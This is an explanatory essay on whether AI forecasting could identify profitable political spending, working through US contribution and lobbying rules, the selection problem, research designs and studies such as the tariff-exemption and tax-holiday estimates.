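# Can AI predict the returns on political spending well enough to matter?

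## What a return on political spending is, and why it is hard to see

Political spending is money that companies, interest groups and individuals spend to influence who holds public office or what officeholders decide. Its three main forms in the United States are contributions to candidates and parties, independent spending on elections, and lobbying, which means paying people to make a case to officials. Economists and political scientists have tried for about fifty years to measure what this money buys. Their estimates range from no return to more than $200 back for each dollar spent.

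A spread that wide seems to leave room for better decisions about where to spend. If AI systems come to forecast politics better than people can, an AI planner (a system that decides where political money goes, or advises the person who decides) might pick out the payments that work and skip the rest. It might also find that few of them work. Judging which is likelier requires knowing what a return on political spending is and why researchers have had such trouble observing one.

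### Where the money goes

A direct contribution goes to a candidate's campaign or to a party, and federal law caps it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the caps. According to its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*, an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election. The primary and general elections count separately, so the limit is $7,000 per candidate over the cycle, according to the law firm Nossaman's alert *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026* (2025). A political action committee, or PAC, pools many people's donations and may give a candidate $5,000 per election once it has enough donors and supports enough candidates. The individual limit applied through the election of November 3, 2026, and the FEC adjusts it for inflation in odd-numbered years, so a new figure is due in early 2027.

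Since 1907, federal law has barred corporations from giving their own funds to federal candidates. A company that wants to give sets up a PAC, which collects money from employees and shareholders. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) puts total PAC giving at around half a billion dollars per two-year cycle since 2010, most of it from corporate PACs. Individuals give far more, and some give with an employer's interests in mind. According to research by Edoardo Teso that Bombardini and Trebbi cite, company directors and executives account for 19% of all federal campaign donations, and their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11% when the member joins a committee that matters to the company. Candidates in the 2026 House and Senate races had raised $3.33 billion from all sources by late October, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which adds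 up FEC filings.

Independent spending has no legal limit. Two court rulings in 2010 led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. In the 2023–24 cycle, which included a presidential race, super PACs spent $2.72 billion, and hybrid PACs, which keep a second account for unlimited money, spent another $1.37 billion, according to the FEC (2025). For the 2026 congressional races, Semblen counts $3.69 billion from all outside groups, more than the candidates raised themselves. About two-thirds of it was spent attacking a candidate rather than supporting one. The 25 largest individual donors to these groups gave at least $1.03 billion.

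The rules on which political money is limited are also changing. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (FEC, 2026), so parties can now spend as much as they like on campaigns they plan with their candidates.

Lobbying is the largest of the three channels and has no cap either. Bloomberg Government, which analyses disclosure filings, puts the 2025 total at about $5.3 billion; another count puts it at $5.1 billion. Two years of lobbying at that rate costs more than candidates and outside groups together spent on the 2026 congressional races. Heavily regulated industries spend the most. Bombardini and Trebbi report that drug and health-product companies spent $384 million in 2023.

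It is hard to work out what lobbying achieves because filings show who paid whom and how much, but rarely which official the lobbyist approached or what the lobbyist wanted. People who spend less than 20% of their time on lobbying do not have to register, so the reported totals are too low. Companies can also seek influence in less visible ways, such as charitable gifts to projects a legislator cares about or donations to non-profit groups that need not name their donors. Some influence requires no spending. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of a company that lets a legislator know it could fund a challenger in the next primary. If the legislator gives way, the company never spends the money, and a researcher sees a favorable decision but no spending linked to it.

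Other democracies regulate political money differently. Canada bars corporations and unions from giving to federal parties and candidates. Britain caps what parties and candidates may spend on campaigns and bans paid political advertising on television and radio, so an estimate of what a dollar of television advertising buys in Ohio has no obvious counterpart there. France bans corporate donations and caps campaign spending. Germany lets companies give directly to parties and relies on disclosure. Most of the research still covers the United States, largely because American disclosure rules, despite their gaps, produce the best data. Bombardini and Trebbi call the restriction of their own survey to one country a severe limitation.

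### The return, worked through

The return on political spending is the value of the policy change that a payment causes, minus the payment, divided by the payment. Since a payment seldom guarantees anything, the value has to be multiplied by how much more likely the payment makes the outcome:

return = (value of the outcome × change in probability − cost) ÷ cost

Suppose a company would gain $20 million from an exemption to a new tariff. It has a 30% chance of getting the exemption if it does nothing, and a 35% chance if it spends $500,000 on lobbyists. The extra 5 percentage points are worth 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, on average. The return is the net gain of $500,000 divided by the $500,000 spent, which is 1. On average, the company gets back each dollar it spends plus one more.

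With everything else in the formula fixed, the return depends heavily on how much the spending changes the probability of getting the exemption. At 2.5 points the company breaks even, and at 10 points it makes a profit of three dollars for every dollar spent. At zero it loses everything it spent, a return of −1, even if the exemption comes through, because there was a 30% chance of that happening anyway. A lobbyist whose client wins will naturally take the credit, but a single case can't show whether the spending raised the probability by 5 points.

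Large stakes make this worse. If the exemption were worth $2 billion instead of $20 million, the same $500,000 would return a net three dollars for every dollar spent by moving the odds a tenth of a percentage point. That effect is far too small for any study of legislation to detect, yet the spending would be an excellent investment. This is part of why scholars disagree about whether companies that spend modest sums are passing up a good investment or are right to spend little on something that hardly works.

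The example so far gives an average return, the return on all the money spent. A company deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal return, which is the return on the next dollar. Suppose a second $500,000 would raise the chance only from 35% to 36%. That extra point is worth $200,000, so the second $500,000 loses 60 cents on the dollar. The average return on the full $1 million is still positive, at 0.2. A consultant could truthfully tell the company that its lobbying pays for itself, even though the company would have done better to stop at the first $500,000. Most published estimates are averages, but a planner deciding where to spend remaining money needs the marginal return for each option.

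Access to officials, meaning meetings and attention, is also different from a changed decision. Bombardini and Trebbi distinguish several routes by which a contribution might affect policy. It can help a friendly candidate win, open a door, form one side of an outright exchange of favors, or serve as a costly signal that the donor cares enough about an issue to pay. They note that researchers find it hard to tell access from exchange in the data. A large effect on access can also mean only a small effect on the decision. Suppose a contribution raises the chance of a meeting from 10% to 40%, and a meeting raises the chance of the tariff exemption by 2 points. A study of meetings would find a 30-point effect, but the effect on the exemption is 30% of 2 points, or 0.6 of a point, worth $120,000 to the company. Whether the contribution is worthwhile depends on its size and on its effect on the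 exemption, which a study of meetings alone does not measure.

### The selection problem

In the 2026 midterms, the candidate with more money behind them won 330 of the 366 called House and Senate races between two nominees, or 90%, by Semblen's count. The pattern is old. Fortune (2026) cites research by the money-in-politics group OpenSecrets in which the higher-spending House candidate wins more than nine times in ten. But incumbents and favorites raise more, as Semblen notes. Donors like to back winners, particularly donors who want a good relationship with the officeholder afterward. Most of these candidates would have won on an equal budget too, so the win rates don't show that money wins elections.

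Spenders choose causes and candidates that would often have succeeded anyway, so success after spending does not prove that the spending worked. This is called the selection problem, and an invented example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose a legislature has 1,000 bills and lobbying has no effect on any of them. One hundred bills are live, meaning the leadership wants them to move, and 40% of those pass. The other 900 are dead, and 2% of them pass. Lobbyists know which bills are live, so companies lobby on 80% of the live bills and only 10% of the dead ones.

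| | Lobbied | Lobbied and passed | Not lobbied | Not lobbied and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live bills | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Dead bills | 90 | 1.8 | 810 | 16.2 |
| All bills | 170 | 33.8 (20%) | 830 | 24.2 (3%) |

Lobbied bills pass about 20% of the time and other bills about 3%. A researcher comparing the two groups would attribute the 17-point difference to lobbying. If each bill were worth $20 million to the company behind it and each lobbying campaign cost $500,000, the researcher would report a net return of nearly six dollars per dollar spent. The true return is −1, because all of the money is wasted.

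Comparing live bills only with other live bills would remove the error, since live bills in this example pass 40% of the time with or without lobbying. But researchers don't know which bills are live, so they have to use a visible sign, such as whether a committee held a hearing. Suppose 90% of live bills and 10% of dead ones get a hearing, whether or not anyone lobbies on them. Comparing lobbied with unlobbied bills separately among those with and without hearings, then averaging the results, reduces the apparent effect from 17 points to about 7.5. That still implies a return of about two dollars for every dollar spent on lobbying that does nothing. Anything lobbyists know about a bill's chances that the researcher doesn't will show up in the results as an effect of lobbying.

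Raw comparisons can also understate the return on political spending. Companies have the most reason to lobby against a bill that threatens them when it looks likely to pass, and incumbents who fear defeat raise and spend more than safe ones. A raw comparison would then make lobbying look useless, or an incumbent's spending look harmful, when the spending may have prevented a worse result. So researchers can't correct every raw estimate by subtracting a fixed amount.

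### Four ways around it

Experiments deal with selection most directly, because the researcher assigns the spending at random. If a coin toss had decided which of the 1,000 bills to lobby on, each half would have held about 50 live bills and 450 dead ones. About 5.8% of each half would have passed, so the estimated effect of lobbying would correctly have been zero. But companies do not choose what to lobby on at random. Experiments have mostly tested cheap things that a researcher can repeat many times, like sending mail to voters or asking for meetings, and it is hard to generalize from those to a two-year campaign over a tax bill.

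An instrument is something that shifts spending but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a well-known lobbyist retires, and the lobbyist's clients spend $200,000 less on average while they look for a replacement. If their success rate falls by 1 percentage point compared with similar firms, the estimated effect is half a point per $100,000. This estimate is valid only if the retirement was otherwise unrelated to the clients' success. Perhaps the lobbyist retired because an allied party had just lost Congress, in which case the clients would have done worse anyway. The estimate is also unreliable if the instrument is weak, meaning it barely shifts spending. If spending had dropped by only $10,000, the calculation would divide by a much smaller number, so a small chance difference in success rates would produce a very large estimated effect.

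Close-election comparisons, which statisticians call regression discontinuity designs, compare donors whose candidate barely won with donors whose candidate barely lost. When a few hundred votes decide a race, the outcome is close to random, so the two groups of donors should be alike in other respects. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a 2015 study of this kind by Pat Akey, which looked at congressional elections outside the regular cycle. Firms that had given to narrow winners earned stock returns about 3% higher than firms that had given to narrow losers, after allowing for general market movements. That is good evidence that investors value having a company's preferred candidate in office. It is weaker evidence of what the contributions bought, because every firm in the comparison had contributed, and some of the winners' backers might have gained just as much without doing so.

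To build a structural model, a researcher writes equations for how companies choose what to spend and how that spending changes the odds of a policy outcome, then finds the values that best reproduce the recorded spending and outcomes. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy lobbying uses this method. Researchers can use such a model to estimate effects that no experiment could test, such as what would happen if every company doubled its budget. But if companies do not choose their spending the way the model assumes, the estimate will be wrong, and the error may not be visible in the data.

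Whatever a study's design, its result comes with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. If many researchers ran the same study on fresh data, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect. In the tariff exemption example, suppose a study estimates that lobbying adds 5 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 10.9. Using the ends of that interval in the formula gives a return anywhere from a loss of about $1.35 on the dollar (the lobbying backfired) to a gain of about $3.35. The data are compatible with no effect and also with a very good investment, though because the interval includes zero, newspapers would probably report that the study found no effect. An interval can be that wide just because a study has too few cases to detect an effect of realistic size.

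A narrow confidence interval doesn't guarantee that an estimate is right either, because it accounts only for chance. In the invented legislature, the usual formula puts the effect of lobbying between about 11 and 23 points, although the true effect is zero. Including more bills would narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong.

### What prediction would have to do

An AI planner that knew exactly which bills were live in the same legislature would forecast passage better than any lobbyist there, but it could not earn its client any money, because lobbying there changes nothing. Forecasting an event, such as whether a bill passes, is a different task from forecasting an effect, which is how much a payment would change the chance of passage. Only forecasts of effects can guide spending.

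Better prediction is worth much only if spending has effects and those effects differ between opportunities. If every $500,000 added the same 5 percentage points to the chance of the same $20 million prize, a planner could do no better than choosing at random. The differences must also be predictable from what someone could know before paying. The outcome of a bill may depend on one senator changing their mind the night before the vote, and money spent on that senator may have had an enormous return that no forecaster could have predicted.

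Finally, others must not cancel the gain. Rivals can match the spending, officials can ask for more once they see what their help is worth, and voters can turn against a candidate who looks bought. There is already some sign of rivals matching each other in American elections. Outside groups spent $1.91 billion on the Republican side of the 2026 congressional races and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side, by Semblen's count. Bombardini and Trebbi, drawing on a 2023 study by Christian Cox, say that super PACs on the left and right partly offset each other, which leaves their net effect on elections small. A planner that found an unusually good race to spend in could lose its advantage if the other side's planner found it too.

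## Campaign contributions and what officeholders do

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns that year spent about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. If contributions buy policy, donors were passing up very large returns. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that the gap remained thirty years later. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 election cycle, and the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement that year. At a 10% profit margin, the contributions would have paid for themselves if they raised the industry's chance of getting the work by 0.1 percentage points.

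Sugar is a more extreme case. In 1985 the House voted 267 to 146 to keep the federal sugar subsidy. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without the industry's contributions the subsidy would have lost, 203 to 210. The industry had given $192,000, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to it over the next five years, or more than $26,000 for every dollar given.

Returns like that should lead existing donors to give more and new ones to start giving, until the next dollar earns about what it would earn elsewhere. The legal caps don't explain why this didn't happen. In 2000 a PAC could give a candidate $10,000 over two years, but the average PAC contribution was $1,700, and only 4% were at or near the cap. Two-fifths of the Fortune 500 had no PAC at all. So either hundreds of large companies were passing up large returns, or estimates like Stratmann's count votes that the industry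 would have won anyway as the result of contributions.

### Giving as participation

Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that most campaign money is not an investment. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, and roughly 21 million people gave an average of $115 each. In this view, people who give such small amounts don't expect to change the tax code. They give because they care about a cause, find a race exciting, or have a friend who asked, much as they give to charity or public radio.

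If that is right, campaign money should grow with people's incomes, not with the size of the government they might hope to profit from. In races for governor between 1976 and 2000, spending per resident rose about one for one with income per resident. After accounting for income, spending did not rise with the size of the state's budget. Presidential campaign spending stayed at roughly the same share of the economy from 1912 to 2000. Top executives have a lot to gain from policy, but 94 of them at 12 of the largest US companies gave about 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns overall.

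Small donors also weaken other donors' bargaining position, because a legislator who can easily replace a company's check has little reason to change a vote for it. In the 1990s, PACs supplied 46% of campaign funds in safe House seats but 31% in the closest races. The share was lower in close races because candidates there needed the most money and turned to individuals to raise it.

This account is partly out of date. It predates the 2010 rulings that led to super PACs, and the 25 people who gave more than $1 billion to outside groups in the 2026 congressional races were plainly not doing the same thing as the $115 donor. But their money went to independent election spending, which works by influencing who wins. The cap on a PAC's direct gifts to a candidate is $10,000 per cycle, as it was in 2000. A company PAC that gave the maximum to each of some 420 incumbents seeking re-election would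 spend about $4.2 million. A company therefore can't put much money into direct giving, however good the returns may be.

### Votes in Congress

Most researchers studying whether contributions change policy have looked at roll-call votes, which record each member's position. They ask whether members who received more from an interest group voted its way more often, after allowing for party and other influences. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed 36 such studies and found that contributions had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 124 of 493 separate estimates, or about one in four. They summarize this as one study in four, but 30 of the 36 studies contain at least one significant estimate.

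One in four estimates is too many for chance alone. If contributions had no effect and every test were unbiased, only about one in forty estimates would be significant in the expected direction. But most of the tests are biased by selection, since groups give to members who already agree with them. The count also leaves out the size of the effects, which few of the papers gave enough information to calculate.

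So the three ran their own analysis of House members from 1978 to 1994. They used the US Chamber of Commerce's score for each member, which is the percentage of 12 to 20 chosen votes per Congress on which the member sided with the Chamber. They then estimated the effect of PAC money on that score, using three increasingly strict sets of controls. The first controlled for the member's party and the partisan lean of the district. The second compared each district only with itself over time, still controlling for party. The third compared each legislator only with himself or herself, across terms with more and less money.

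| What the comparison holds fixed | Effect on the score of $60,000 more from corporate PACs | Effect on the score of $50,000 more from labor PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Party and the district's partisan lean | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Party and the district itself | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| The individual legislator | +0.1 | −0.7 |

The estimates in the last row are not distinguishable from zero. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican moves the score by 30 to 40 points, so even the uncorrected effect of $60,000 in corporate money, a large sum for one member, is small compared with the effect of party. Scores from five other groups, including the AFL-CIO labor federation and the League of Conservation Voters, showed similar patterns.

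The most tightly controlled comparison, of legislators with themselves over time, can miss some kinds of influence. A member who took the same sum from the same donors for sixteen years, and voted with them throughout, contributes nothing to the estimate because neither the money nor the votes changed. The comparison would also miss a clause that a donor got into a bill in committee, before any recorded vote. Two of the 36 earlier studies that also compared legislators with themselves reached different results. One, on a wide variety of votes, found significant effects in 5 of 50 estimates, and the other, on banking bills, found them in 6 of 6. It is fair to conclude that PAC money has little effect on a member's general voting record, but it is less certain whether it can change a few votes on a narrow bill that most voters never hear about.

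### Meetings

Legislators might meet with donors without changing their votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran the first randomized field experiment on whether donors get more access. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, was asking House members to cosponsor a bill that would ban a chemical. The experiment covered 191 districts whose representatives all belonged to one party and had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, the group found about a dozen of its own members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to meet with their representative's office.

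The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts. They randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with the word "constituents" instead. Everyone who came to a meeting was a donor, so the only difference was what the office knew. To keep staff from treating the two sets of offices differently, the group sending the emails used prewritten replies and sent no more than two requests.

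| Most senior person who agreed to meet | 127 offices told "constituents" | 64 offices told "donors" | Chance of so large a gap if the label made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they were three to five times as likely to get one with somebody senior. Because the "donor" offices were drawn at random, this difference cannot be explained by legislators simply meeting their allies. The ratios are rough because they are based on very few meetings. Eight of the 64 "donor" offices offered a meeting with the chief of staff or the member, compared with three of the 127 others.

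Kalla and Broockman measured the effect of being known as a donor, without tying it to a dollar amount. The emails included no names or amounts, and no claim that anyone had given to the representative. The effect is probably larger for someone who writes a large check to the member and meets them at a fundraiser. On the other hand, some offices may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

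The experiment also did not show whether the meetings changed anything. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. The offices of several cosponsors had never answered the emails. The House never voted on the bill. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few cosponsors, they could not have detected a real effect of a few percentage points.

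Access can still be worth something. The experiment found a 10-point rise in senior meetings, which would be worth $40,000 to the company in the previous section's tariff example. That would be a good return on a $5,000 check but a poor one on regular giving that totals $100,000. However, the example uses an invented figure for what a meeting achieves, and the experiment provides no way to estimate the real one.

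### What investors think a friendly winner is worth

Contributions could benefit a company in ways that neither roll calls nor appointment books record, such as a contract or a lenient inspection. If investors have a good sense of what an ally in office is worth to a company, its share price should move when one wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this in a research brief for the Cato Institute. They collected nearly 19,000 elections for Congress, governorships and state legislatures over three decades, and looked for races in which a listed company had given to only one of the two candidates. They then compared the company's abnormal stock return, the movement that the wider market doesn't account for, after that candidate's narrow wins and narrow losses.

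Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that, in an early version of one study, a win for a candidate the company had donated to raised its share price by 0.05%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out a benefit of more than 0.3% of the company's value. The null result held for governors and senators, for large and small companies, and for elections before and after the Supreme Court loosened the rules on corporate money in 2010.

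This study cannot show that contributions don't pay, though people often cite it as proof. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, spread over several races. A gain of 0.05% in company value would be $500,000, or about $133 for each dollar given. A gain of 0.3% would be $3 million, or $800 for each dollar. With no gain, the company would lose the whole $3,750. The data are compatible with all three outcomes, so although the estimate is precise as a share of company value, it is close to useless as a measure of the return on contributions.

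It does limit the total gain, which helps explain Tullock's puzzle. Individuals fund corporate PACs with their own money. A chief executive who owns a tenth of a percent of a $1 billion company would gain at most $3,000 from the election of one more friendly candidate. The company as a whole might make a large profit from a contribution even though each person who could fund it would lose money by doing so.

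The design mostly misses powerful committee chairs in safe seats, the people a company would most want to please, because they are almost never in close races. To widen the sample, the researchers also tracked 119 Senate races on the betting market InTrade and checked whether share prices rose when the odds improved for the candidates the companies had supported. They found no significant relationship there either, though this test depends on both the betting market and the stock market pricing news correctly.

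Pat Akey's 2015 close-election study, described in the previous section, supports the opposite conclusion. An earlier draft, *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013), put the gap between backers of narrow winners and narrow losers at 1.7% to 6.8% of company value, at least five times the ceiling that Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch found. Akey used off-calendar elections, so no other election results moved the market on the same night. But there are few such elections, and small samples that produce a significant result tend to exaggerate the effect. The size is also hard to believe. *Corporate Political Contributions and Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov 2009) found that the average contributing company had backed 53 winning candidates over five years. At 1.7% each, and if the effects added up, those winners would account for about 90% of the company's value.

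Cooper and colleagues found a large positive association between the number of candidates a company supported and its stock returns. They matched about 820,000 PAC contributions between 1979 and 2004 to 1,930 listed companies and counted how many candidates each company had supported over the previous five years. A portfolio weighted toward the companies that supported the most candidates earned 0.21% a month, or about 2.4% a year, more than a standard model predicted. The association was stronger when the candidates ran in the company's home state.

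For a company worth $1 billion, 2.4% a year is $24 million, while the average company gave about $65,000 over two years. Tullock's question applies to that ratio. The obvious explanation is that thriving companies with large government-relations departments back many candidates, and would have thrived anyway. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch make this objection to all comparisons of companies that give more with companies that give less, and Cooper and colleagues say their evidence does not settle causation. Contribution records are also public, so if investors thought giving helped companies, they would immediately bid up the shares of those that gave more, and later returns would be ordinary. Returns that stay high for years mean either that investors missed the pattern or that these companies carried risks the model leaves out, and neither is evidence of favors.

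Changes in the law offer a cleaner test than differences between companies. *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?* (Fouirnaies and Fowler, 2021) examines insurance, one of the most politically active industries at the state level. States have tightened and loosened their limits on corporate giving at different times, so the study compares how the industry fared in the same state under different rules. Across several outcomes and several kinds of reform, it finds little sign that being allowed to give helped the industry. This is good evidence against the idea that insurers collectively buy lenient regulation, but weaker evidence about favors for one insurer at the expense of another, which could cancel out in industry-wide figures.

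### Exemptions from the China tariffs

The best evidence that contributions matter comes from exemptions to the tariffs that the first Trump administration began to impose on Chinese goods in 2018. Importers applied product by product to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which alone ruled on the requests, without effective outside oversight. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, analyzed 7,015 requests from listed companies, of which the agency approved 14.6%.

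They compared the outcomes with what each company's PAC had given in the 2016 election cycle, relative to the company's size. Companies that gave more to Republicans, who held the White House, had a higher chance of approval, and companies that gave more to Democrats had a lower one. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely companies' giving varied, raised the predicted chance by 3.9 percentage points for Republican contributions and lowered it by 3.4 for Democratic ones. From a baseline of 14.6%, that gives a chance of about 18.5% for a company that gave one standard deviation more to Republicans than an otherwise similar company, and about 11.2% for one that gave one standard deviation more to Democrats. These figures are predictions from a statistical model, not the approval rates of two groups of donors.

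Companies were evidently not giving in order to win exemptions, because the contributions came before the tariffs and share prices fell when the administration announced the tariffs. That rules out one kind of selection, but companies that lean Republican might also be in industries or states that the administration wanted to protect. The partisan pattern held when Fotak and colleagues dropped Republican states, when they compared companies within the same state, and when they controlled for industry and number of employees. It also held among products for which several companies had applied and received different answers. The effect of lobbying lost statistical significance in several of these checks.

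The penalty for Democratic donors is the most telling result because it suggests retaliation. A company that earns an official's trust by supplying useful information should not do worse for having given to the other party. Most donors in the data gave to both parties, and on average their Republican contributions helped them more than their Democratic contributions hurt.

Still, the agency mostly followed its own rules. Products from industries that China had marked as strategic were 67 percentage points less likely to get an exemption, and almost never got one. Fotak and colleagues estimate that all political spending together raised the number of approvals from about 930 to 1,024.

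Their figures for the money at stake are less convincing. Share prices rose by about half a percent when the agency approved a request, a gain of $51 million for the median company. From this they estimate a total gain of $57 billion across the sample. But the tariffs raised only about $34 billion in their first year, and exemptions lasted a year unless renewed, so it is hard to see how relief for a seventh of these requests could have been worth more than that. To save $51 million in a year at a 25% tariff, a company would have to import about $200 million of a single product.

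The same calculation produces an implausible return. Fotak and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in Republican giving was worth $39 million to the average applicant. Average giving to Republicans was $2 per $1 million of assets, or about $15,000 for a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which is typical of the sample. Even if a standard deviation were ten times that average, the return would be more than $250 per dollar. The direction of the effect looks sound, but the estimated size is probably too large to use for budgeting.

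### Where officials decide firm by firm

One possible explanation for these differing results is that money matters more where one office decides company by company, with wide discretion, than where a legislature votes in public. A House member who votes against the district's wishes has to explain it at the next election, while an official who turns down one request for an exemption on grill parts probably never has to explain it to anyone.

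Companies could also apply for exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs that the same administration imposed in 2018, but the Commerce Department ran that process, published requests so the public could object, and had an inspector general watching. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of those requests and found no link between political spending and approval, which is what the discretion account predicts. But the department approved almost 89% of the requests, so applicants didn't need favors to succeed.

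Health insurance also offers some support. State officials choose the private insurers that run much of Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and set what it pays them. In *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, Wen found that insurers that gave more in states with a history of corruption collected more in premiums from public programs, above all Medicaid, where state officials have the most say. After a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, *McDonnell v. United States*, made corruption harder to prosecute, insurers' Medicaid and Medicare premiums from the more corrupt states rose by about $15 million relative to those from other states. But states were also expanding Medicaid at different times in those years, which raises premiums regardless of donations. The financial gains were also strongest for donations to candidates in federal races, which is odd if the favors came from officials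 running state programs. Wen's explanation is that state officials seeking federal office feel less accountable to local voters.

Other results don't fit. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch found no gain in share prices when they looked at governors alone, though governors appoint regulators and influence contracts. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a 1995 study of federal decisions on duties against underpriced or subsidized imports, which officials also make case by case. In that study, an industry's PAC contributions typically had no effect on its chances of a favorable decision. Perhaps the law leaves those officials less room to choose. But then discretion has to mean something narrower than deciding case by case, and researchers would need to define it before seeing the results.

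Part of the pattern may come from what researchers can detect. When an agency rules on 7,000 requests, they have 7,000 outcomes, each tied to a named company, which is enough to detect an effect of 4 percentage points. A single tax bill gives them no comparable sample, so they can't show that a contribution raised the odds of one clause by the same amount. Money could therefore matter equally in both places and still show an effect only in the agency data. The discretion account is the best available explanation of the contrast between the China tariffs and the roll calls, but it rests on evidence from a handful of programs.

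If this is right, the value of a contribution depends heavily on who later holds the office and what that person gets to decide. The companies that gained in the China program from donating to Republicans made those donations in 2016, before anyone outside the campaign could know that there would be a tariff of that size, an exemption process, or a Republican president to run it.

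## Lobbying and its measured returns

Estimates of the returns on lobbying disagree widely, and the best-known one does the least to correct for selection. These returns should still be easier to estimate than those on campaign contributions, because companies that lobby usually want something specific and federal law has required them to report their spending since 1995.

### The $220 figure

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 briefly let US multinationals bring home profits held abroad at a tax rate of at most 5.25% instead of 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared what companies spent lobbying for this tax holiday with the tax they saved, and reported a return of more than $220 for every dollar. Eli Lilly, for example, spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to the University of Kansas press release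 *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

*$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009) reprints a passage from a study that identifies 93 companies that lobbied for the tax holiday. They spent $282.7 million on lobbying, brought home $208 billion and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or $221 for each dollar spent. But crediting the whole saving to the lobbying assumes that the holiday had no chance of passing without these companies and was certain to pass with them. If they raised its chance by 5 percentage points, their expected return was about $11 per dollar. They would have broken even at just under half a point.

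The tax holiday had some chance of passing without the lobbying. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how the World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and the European Union was imposing tariffs that rose every month until Congress repealed it. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, which made some kind of corporate tax relief likely. Multinationals and exporters lobbied over what form it should take, and both groups got some relief.

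In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition to lobby for a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and gave up in March 2012, having found little support in Congress, so their return was −100%. An average over only the companies that benefited from one law leaves out failed campaigns like this one.

The figure is also a return for the whole group, so it is weak evidence of what any one member gained by lobbying. Another 383 companies in the study did not lobby and still brought home about $90 billion at the same low rate. If Eli Lilly had spent nothing, the other 92 lobbying companies might well have won the tax holiday anyway.

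The estimated tax saving is probably too high. It is based on 30 cents for each dollar brought home, the full gap between the two tax rates, but companies can deduct taxes already paid abroad from what they owe in the United States. At the median foreign tax rate in Chen and colleagues' sample, 25.6%, the holiday saved only 8 cents per dollar, which would reduce the $220 to about $59. The companies with the most money abroad probably paid lower foreign rates, so the right number is likely between the two. Companies also would not have paid some of this tax without the holiday, because many would have left the profits abroad and owed nothing yet.

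Chen and colleagues tried to correct for selection with an instrument. For each of about 500 politically active multinationals, they found the member of Congress who had received the most money from the company's PAC in the previous cycle, and used that member's ideology to predict how much the company would lobby. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. When they used total lobbying instead of the increase in lobbying, the figure was about $7 million with the instrument and about $22 million without it.

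The $32 million estimate rests on a weak instrument. It scored 2.8 on the usual test of strength, against a recommended minimum of about 9. The instrument passes easily for total lobbying, but both estimates have a more basic problem, which is that any company could use the law once it passed. Lobbying could help a company bring home more money only by helping to pass the law, and that helped companies that had not lobbied just as much. Differences in how much companies brought home therefore mostly reflect how much profit each had abroad, and companies with more abroad had more reason to lobby.

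The estimated return per dollar also falls steeply as spending rises. Chen and colleagues used the cube root of lobbying spending, so eight times the spending only doubles the tax saving. By that formula, if $1 million of lobbying saves $7.2 million, $8 million saves $14.4 million, and the additional $7 million saves only about a dollar per dollar spent. But they chose the cube root because spending data are very uneven, so the rate of decline is an assumption.

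### Tax rates in general

*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) avoided the problem of studying a single law by looking at all US companies with public accounts. It found that companies that lobby more in one year pay a lower effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) in the next. For the average company that lobbies, 1% more lobbying spending was associated with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

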